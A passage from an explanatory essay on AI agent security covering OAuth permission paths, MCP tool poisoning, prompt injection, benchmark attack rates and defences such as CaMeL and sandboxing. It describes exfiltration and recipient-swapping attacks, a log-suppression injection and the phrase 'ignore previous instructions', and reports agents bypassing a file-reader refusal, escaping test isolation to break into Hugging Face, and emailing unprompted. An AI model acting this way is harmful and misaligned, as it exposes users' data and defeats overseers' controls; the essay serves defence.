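Commentators also predict that agents will cause harm by combining permissions that are each reasonable alone. The Hacker News describes a finance employee who connects one AI tool to a calendar and mailbox, another to the company's shared drive and a third to the customer database. Each connection's owner may have reviewed it, but nobody has reviewed all three together. The article calls this a "toxic combination" and predicts that MCP servers will be the next such target.

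Suppose a user connects ten apps to one agent and approves each on its own consent screen. The agent can then pass data from any app to any other, which gives 10 × 9 = 90 directed paths that the consent screens don't show. An eleventh app requires only one more screen but adds 20 more such paths.

An agent connected to ten apps has at most 90 paths between them, because each path requires it to read from one app and write to another. Making one app read-only removes nine of these paths. If the agent can write to only three of the ten apps, 27 paths remain (3 × 9).

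The agent's model chooses among these paths at run time, and text it has just read can affect the choice. OAuth cannot check that choice. A scope limits which data an app may access and which actions it may take, but not the purpose, so permission to read mail covers both finding a hotel confirmation and collecting password-reset codes.

Resource indicators prevent a token for one service from working at another, but they don't stop an agent from using each token at the correct service and carrying data between the services in its context window.

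Harm can also occur without an attacker. Security Point Break gives the example of an agent that is asked to organise an inbox and reads old personnel discussions and customer disputes because more context usually improves its answers. Every request it makes is within its permissions.

So far, the evidence for the two predictions differs. The Vercel breach supports the warning about careless grants to AI tools, though attackers in the Drift breach had already exploited an app's standing access without using an agent. As of December 2026, there seems to be no well-documented theft in which a prompt injection made an agent carry data between apps that its user had approved separately. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, and companies may not notice real ones because each app's logs would show only permitted requests.

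### What the proposed remedies would stop

The remedies people propose address different failures. A rough assessment against three cases looks like this.

| Remedy | Fake "Google Docs" app | Stolen Drift tokens | Agent misled by a stranger's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of apps before they can ask users | Probably prevents it | No effect, since Drift was genuine | No effect |
| Grants that expire without new consent | Little effect | Protects former customers | Removes forgotten apps from the agent's reach |
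| Tokens tied to a network or key | No effect | Often prevents their use | No effect |
| Central approval by an employer | Prevents it on managed accounts | Makes revocation easier | No effect on approved apps |
| Checks on each tool call | No effect | No effect | Blocks some paths |

Access tokens are already short-lived, so proposals for short-lived grants mainly concern refresh tokens. Expiry would remove forgotten apps, but active customers of Drift would have renewed their consent, and a misled agent can do damage within minutes. The Hacker News suggests flagging any grant that has gone more than 30 days without new consent. If every flag led to a new consent screen, someone with ten apps would see about 120 a year and would probably stop reading them. Parecki says developers chose lasting grants to avoid the annoyance of repeated consent requests.

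There is some evidence that tying tokens to a network helps. Okta reported that someone tried to use a stolen Drift token to access Okta's Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved IP addresses. This works well for a vendor's servers but less well for an agent on a laptop that moves between networks.

Central approval has advanced furthest. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an MCP extension that became stable in June 2026. An administrator approves a server once in the company's identity provider, the service that manages staff logins. When an employee signs in, the client receives a signed statement from the identity provider and exchanges it for a token at the MCP server's authorization server, so the employee sees no separate consent screen. Okta was the first supported provider, and early adopters included Anthropic,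 Visual Studio Code, Atlassian and Figma.

Central control addresses a real gap, since Parecki says administrators often can't see when a worker connects an agent to a company app unless that app reports it. It also spares employees from judging whether to approve an app, which consent phishing has shown they often get wrong. But an employee could still approve an unlisted AI tool in any app that accepts grants from outside the system. Okta sells this kind of control, so its enthusiasm, and to some extent Parecki's, is unsurprising.

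Central approval may also increase the number of connections. Carleton complains that the effort of authorizing each server "keeps most of them switched off". Under the extension, a new employee could have ten connected servers, and all ninety paths between them, on the first day. An administrator would have approved every server, but the paths would still need a separate review.

Gateways come closer to controlling those paths. Obot's *Dangerous MCP OAuth Shortcuts are Ruining Security* recommends sending all tool calls through one gateway, which checks tokens and applies the company's rules. The gateway could, for instance, require a person's approval before an agent that has read private mail posts to an outside service. Obot, which sells a gateway, says this design eliminates the consent failures of individual proxies. That is too optimistic, because a gateway can itself have the confused-deputy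 flaw, although a company would have to fix it in only one place.

Individuals have few of these options, but they can connect fewer apps, prefer read-only access and revoke old grants in their account settings. Security Point Break describes people periodically searching those settings for apps they no longer remember connecting.

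## What changes when the connected program acts on natural language

An OAuth scope limits what an agent may do, but the model chooses among the permitted actions based on the text in its context window, some of which comes from strangers. A malicious browser control or npm package did only what its author had programmed, whereas an agent running only harmless code can still do damage because of a sentence in an email it reads.

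### One stream of tokens

A model has no separate inputs for orders and for reading matter. Before it runs, the application joins everything in the context window into one sequence, cuts the sequence into tokens and replaces each token with a number. The model then computes

P(next token | token 1, token 2, …, token n),

which is a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far. The application picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Nothing in this formula sets some tokens apart as commands. A sentence in an email can change the probabilities just as a sentence from the hotel guest can.

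Developers use special tokens to mark where text from each source begins, such as the guest's message or a tool's result, and a careful application stops outsiders from inserting those tokens. Training teaches the model to give more weight to some sources than to others. But clever wording can overcome this learned tendency, whereas an operating system applies a rule when it refuses to open a file.

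Making the model ignore every instruction in outside text wouldn't help, because the user may want some of them followed. For example, a hotel's email may say "please reply with your arrival time", and the guest may want the assistant to do so. Whether a sentence is an order depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, neither of which can be determined from the wording alone. CERT.at (2025), Austria's national computer emergency team, illustrates the confusion with a story about an actor who slipped a marriage promise into a colleague's copy of the script. The colleague spoke the line on set, raising the question of whether he was now engaged.

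### SQL injection and the cereal whistle

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. Suppose a hotel's website lets guests look up a booking by surname. A careless developer pastes whatever the visitor types into a command in SQL, the usual language for querying databases:

```sql
SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE surname = 'Smith'
```

A visitor who types `x' OR 'a'='a` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everyone's bookings. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the developer sends the command with a placeholder:

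```sql
SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE surname = ?
```

The database parses the command before it fills in the surname. It can therefore only compare what the visitor types with guests' surnames, and `x' OR 'a'='a` matches none of them.

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, warns against comparing the two attacks. He says that many people with experience in web security assume they are alike, and may therefore expect prompt injection to have an equivalent of the parameterised query. He argues that it has none, because a language model doesn't distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it, the model has no placeholder to keep the CV's text separate from the recruiter's instructions.

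David C proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whom it is acting for. With a language model, he says, they can only make attacks less likely and limit the harm from those that succeed. If the remaining risk is too great, a language model may be the wrong tool.

In his history of SQL injection, researchers described the flaw in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Parameterised queries, a complete and easy fix, were available for much of that time. A flaw without such a fix could last longer.

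A language model predicts each token from the text before it, whether that text is instructions or data, so nothing guarantees that it will keep the two separate. Only testing can show how often it will confuse them, which could be once in ten attempts or once in a million.

Security writer Bruce Schneier prefers a comparison with the telephone in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), published on Schneier on Security. The American phone network once sent its control signals down the same line as callers' voices. A 2,600-hertz tone signaled that a long-distance line was free, so a caller who played that tone into the phone could take over the line and make calls without paying. Phone hacker John Draper found that a toy whistle from a cereal box made the right sound.

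AT&T could change its tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but each measure stopped only particular tricks. The lasting fix was Signaling System 7 (SS7), which became a standard in the 1980s and moved the commands to a channel that callers couldn't reach, so whistling into the phone no longer worked.

Schneier doesn't expect the phone network's fix to work for language models. A phone network can carry a conversation without interpreting it, but an assistant is only useful if the text of an email can affect what it does next. He allows that a researcher may someday find a way to separate data from commands. Until then he expects piecemeal defences like AT&T's.

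Separate channels also didn't fully secure telephone networks. SS7 accepted signaling messages from any phone company connected to it, and in 2017 criminals exploited this to intercept login codes that German banks texted to customers. Even a model that could separate instructions from data would need a way to verify who sent the instructions.

### One server's description, another server's tool

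The best-known demonstration of tool poisoning comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), from which the Cross article took several of its attacks. The researchers gave the coding agent Cursor a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description included instructions for the model to first read the user's MCP settings and private login key, then pass them along in an extra field called a side note. The model was also supposed to talk about mathematics without mentioning the files, and it followed all of these instructions. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog left out most of what the model was sending, including the key.

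In a second experiment, the malicious server didn't need anyone to use its tool.

1. The user connects two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with a tool for adding numbers.
2. The host puts both descriptions into the model's context window.
3. The malicious description claims that, because of a technical problem, all email must go to a certain address, which belongs to the attacker.
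4. The user asks the agent to email a friend. The model writes a call to the trusted tool but fills in the attacker's address.
5. The trusted server sends the message as requested.

The adding tool never ran, and the log would have shown only a call to a trusted tool with the wrong recipient. One npm package can also interfere with another in the same program, but only through code that a reviewer can look for. The malicious server needed only a false statement about someone else's tool, so its code could have contained nothing for a reviewer to find.

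Invariant Labs recommends showing users the full tool descriptions, recording a checksum of each approved description so that the client can detect changes, and controlling what data passes between servers. It sold a product for controlling that data. Checksums take little effort and would catch many rug pulls, in which a server changes a description after the user has approved it, but they don't help when a description is malicious from the start.

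Suspicious MCP servers may more often contain malicious instructions for the model than code that runs on installation or loading. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* covers an OX Security study of 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Among the MCP servers that OX flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, while 16% ran code as soon as someone installed or loaded them. OX says 82% of the flagged servers were already malicious in the first version it saw. These percentages cover only flagged servers, so they don't show how common poisoned descriptions are among all MCP servers.

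### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The hotel guest's assistant has all three. Its mailbox holds private messages and accepts mail from anyone, and its web tool can send stolen text out in a URL.

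Willison argues that people who combine their own tools can stay safe only by removing one of the three. He doesn't accept a filter as a substitute. Vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, but he calls that rate "very much a failing grade" in web security, where an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through.

Each removal makes the assistant less useful to the hotel guest. Without the mailbox, the assistant could look up parking but not find the booking. It could instead read only messages from known senders, but a known sender's account may be hijacked, or the sender may quote a stranger. Willison considers outside communication the easiest to restrict. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts it by limiting the network requests that could carry data out. Injected text can still distort ChatGPT's answers in this mode,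 which OpenAI's head of security described as a trade-off for people at elevated risk.

It is difficult to block every way an agent can send data out. Willison's posts tagged "lethal-trifecta" describe how Anthropic limited the web tool in its Claude chatbot to addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page the tool had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul then built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, leading to further pages of letters. Claude spelled out the user's name by following the links, and the site's log recorded the name. Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it had fetched.

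The trifecta addresses theft, but not other damage agents can do. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point describes an unnamed company that used agents to read its security logs. Attackers wrote an instruction into a free-text field of their own web requests, telling the agent to stop recording traffic from their address for ten minutes. The agent followed the instruction, and the attack went unnoticed. The attack didn't require the agent to send private data outside the company. This is one vendor's anecdote, but also one of the few public accounts of criminals using the technique successfully.

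### What the attack rates measure

Four sets of tests give very different rates, mostly because they ask different questions.

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured tool poisoning using 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers. With help from language models, they wrote poisoned descriptions for an extra tool on each server. In each test, the model being tested received the real descriptions and the poisoned one, followed by an innocent request such as creating a file. The attack succeeded if the model called a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action. The abstract reports 1,348 test cases, but the counts for the three attack types add up to 1,497.

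The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The "20 agents" in the study are 16 models, four of which the researchers tested with and without step-by-step reasoning. The attacks succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, and least often against Qwen3-14b without reasoning, at 5.1%. Reasoning made the Qwen3 models easier to attack, raising the success rate against the smallest from 14% to 41.8%. Wang and colleagues think more capable models follow instructions better, including malicious ones. Even the most cautious model refused outright less than 3% of the time.

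Attacks succeeded most often when they left the user's request in place and changed one detail, such as the recipient of an email. When the researchers copied attacks from an older benchmark into tool descriptions, almost none worked, because those attacks were bare commands. A tool description is in the context window before the user asks for anything, so an attack placed there has to state when to act and give a plausible reason to be effective. The success rates are a poor guide to current products because all the models date from 2025 or earlier and the test left out any confirmation step or filter that a real client might add.

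*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt to them. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, usually using a fixed list of known attacks. The researchers instead used a program that repeatedly proposes an attack, scores how close it came to working and uses the score to write the next one. They also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. Some of the defences were meant to stop users from extracting forbidden content, so the table covers only those aimed at prompt injection for which the study gives a comparable rate.

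| Type of defence | How it works | Examples | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks which text to trust, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering | A second model looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
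| Filtering | As above | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Runs the model a second time on a different task and compares its tool calls | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The two prompting defences had let through as little as 1% of fixed attacks, and Meta SecAlign 2%. Some of the successful attacks imitated messages from the system. Others presented the harmful step as part of the user's own task, such as deleting a file to comply with a company's calendar policy. A filter can hardly block sentences like that without also blocking ordinary office email. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded every time.

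Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages such as plenty of computing power and, against filters, access to the filter's confidence score. A criminal attacking a commercial product may have neither. The study shows that these defences can't stop a determined attacker, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary attacks get past them.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a large public test of agents held in early 2026. The security company Gray Swan ran it as a competition with $40,000 in prizes and support from AI companies and the British and American governments. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To win, an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions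 for the assistant to mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 8,648 successes in all. Robustness was only weakly related to general ability here, which suggests that the pattern Wang and colleagues saw does not always hold.

The 0.5% success rate is low partly because it counts every attempt, including a participant's failed drafts. Attackers needed about 200 attempts per success against the most resistant model and about 12 against the least resistant. The organisers paid less than $5 in prize money for each successful attack. Some attacks worked with few changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against models from several companies. Participants kept succeeding at a steady rate throughout the competition, so they weren't running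 out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-message attacks. Participants could see the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action to aim for, advantages a stranger emailing a real user wouldn't have. But the test excluded attackers who can hold a conversation, like the malicious research assistant in Unit 42's A2A demonstration.

The results for newer models look much better. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most plans for its coding agent, Claude Code. Instead of asking the user to approve each action, auto mode uses a classifier to check the agent's actions and block risky ones. Anthropic hired an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test it on 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. Willison reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5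 or Sonnet 5. An Anthropic engineer suggested the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta".

That is a real improvement, but the lack of successes doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the 720 attempts were independent, the rate could plausibly be as high as 0.4%. They were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, though, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. If only the scenarios count, the upper limit is about 4%. Anthropic also paid for the test, and Willison wants more independent confirmation.

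Within three weeks of Willison's post, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run harmful code in auto mode with Opus 5. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, he succeeded in three or four of five runs, depending on the version of the attack, and said that these samples were small. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, later added a correction that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction hidden in a web page. Auto mode may therefore resist the attacks in Trajectory's test and still miss a different kind of attack.

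### What each defence guarantees

Training can lower the rate of successful attacks, and the gap between the models in the 2026 competition suggests that companies have become better at this training. But it doesn't guarantee protection against attacks unlike those in the training data. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may be the same attack repeated many times.

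Filters don't guarantee protection either, but developers can add them without changing the model. Nasr and colleagues consider them useful against unsophisticated attacks. Filters require an extra check on every message and sometimes block harmless text. Lists of forbidden phrases are the weakest kind, because an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in many ways.

CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, does offer a guarantee, because it doesn't rely on a model to recognise an attack. The design, introduced in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, uses two models and a conventional program. For the hotel guest, it would work roughly as follows.

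1. The first model reads only the guest's request. It writes a short program: search the mailbox for the confirmation, extract the hotel's name, search the web for that name and "parking", and report the answer.
2. The second model reads the email and extracts the name. It has no access to tools, so an instruction hidden in the email can't make it open or send anything.
3. A conventional program carries out the steps and records where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks a policy on what may go where.

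A stranger's email can't add a step that looks for password-reset codes, because the first model finished the plan without reading it. But the email could still make the second model return the wrong hotel, so the guest might get a false answer. The policy also has to either allow a name from a private mailbox to go to a search company or ask the guest. Somebody has to write such policies, and strict ones will show the user many requests for approval. The design doesn't work well for requests like "do whatever the hotel asks in its email", because no model can write the plan before reading the message.

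On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The drop is modest, though real users may make messier requests than those in the benchmark. CaMeL was not among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, advises designers to give an agent no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. A person should supervise any agent that needs all three. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta, but its third property also includes actions such as deleting files.

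The hotel guest could follow the rule by using two sessions, one that reads the mailbox and reports the hotel's name, and a fresh one that looks up the parking. An attacker's email would then never be in the same context window as the web tool. But the guest would have to copy the name between sessions, and agents are supposed to remove that kind of chore. The rule also permits an agent that reads strangers' text and can take actions, if it has no access to anything sensitive. Such an agent can't leak the guest's mail, but it could still post abuse in public or waste money.

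Human supervision gives less protection than it appears to. In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, one of the agent's routine permission requests was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic says auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. The company had an interest in that result, and people may be more careful with their own files than in a paid test. Even so, the finding fits the long record of users clicking through ActiveX prompts, and it counts against any defence that relies on frequent approval.

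David C relays a stricter principle from a discussion between Willison and the programmer Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that had just read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't search the rest of the mailbox. That would prevent the theft of reset codes, but also most of what people want from an email assistant.

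### Managing agents like staff or like web pages

Strangers can already trick the human assistants that organisations employ, so some people think this problem is less new than it appears. A reader commenting on Schneier's telephone essay asked whether anyone can trust a human assistant by the same standard. Schneier replied that what matters is whether people and machines "make the same kinds of mistakes". People have thousands of years of experience with human mistakes and very little with those of AI assistants.

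In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier and Barath Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. The worker refuses because of instinct, experience of whom to trust, and training in procedures. The worker can also stop and ask the manager when something feels wrong. Schneier and Raghavan say that language models lack this reflex and tend to answer confidently instead. They recommend a narrowly trained drive-through agent that passes anything unusual to a person.

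The comparison with staff explains why the most reliable defences limit authority. Companies assume clerks can be fooled, so they cap what one clerk can pay out and require a second signature for larger amounts. The same limits work for agents, however the model interprets its instructions. Schneier and Raghavan's claim that models are far more gullible than people now looks doubtful for the best models, given how many of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

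A message that deceives one copy of an assistant tends to deceive the others, whereas human clerks vary in what deceives them. Clerks also warn each other after a fraud, but an agent in a new session has no record of the earlier fraud unless its vendor or owner has changed something.

The other reassuring comparison is with the browser, which runs strangers' code safely by confining it. Rehberger concludes from his attack on auto mode that agents should be confined too, and Willison agrees. They advise running unattended coding agents in a container or virtual machine, restricting what the agent can contact, and keeping passwords and keys out of its reach. Confinement works well for writing software, where an agent can do most of its job on a copy of the code. It also protects against attacks nobody has thought of yet, since it doesn't depend on recognising them.

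Confinement protects the data and tools an agent doesn't need, so it does less for an email assistant, whose job is to handle private messages and contact other people. Likewise, a sandbox around each MCP server would not have protected the hotel guest.

An agent may also look for a way around its limits. The security company PromptArmor tested Google's coding tool Antigravity with a web page containing hidden instructions to collect passwords. Antigravity's file reader refused to open the file containing the passwords, so the model printed it from the command line instead. The attacker had not supplied this workaround. When one method fails, an agent can try another that the attacker didn't think of, which a web page cannot do on its own.

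### Harm that needs no attacker

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated. Nobody outside OpenAI had injected instructions into them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

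OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, both published reports in August. According to METR, the agents exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board, and many of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers. If so, they broke in to do well at an assigned task.

The precedents include accidents, such as when Azer Koçulu removed left-pad from npm and broke thousands of projects without meaning to harm their users. But none of the five includes a plugin, package, camera or OAuth app that chose to break into another company because that would help with its work. When one of them was used in an attack, a person had written the attack or was giving the orders. The agent that sent Rob Pike an unwanted thank-you email is a mild case of the same kind as the Hugging Face incident,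 since nobody told it to write to him.

Most of the remedies in those histories verify who a sender or publisher is, or let the user decide whether to trust them. Domain checks, signatures, registry reviews and consent screens would have been irrelevant here, because OpenAI had started the agents itself and knew whose they were. The browser's sandbox is the closest thing to a useful lesson, but browser makers designed it to contain programs that stay the same between attempts, while OpenAI's isolation had to contain many agents that could share what they learned about getting out.
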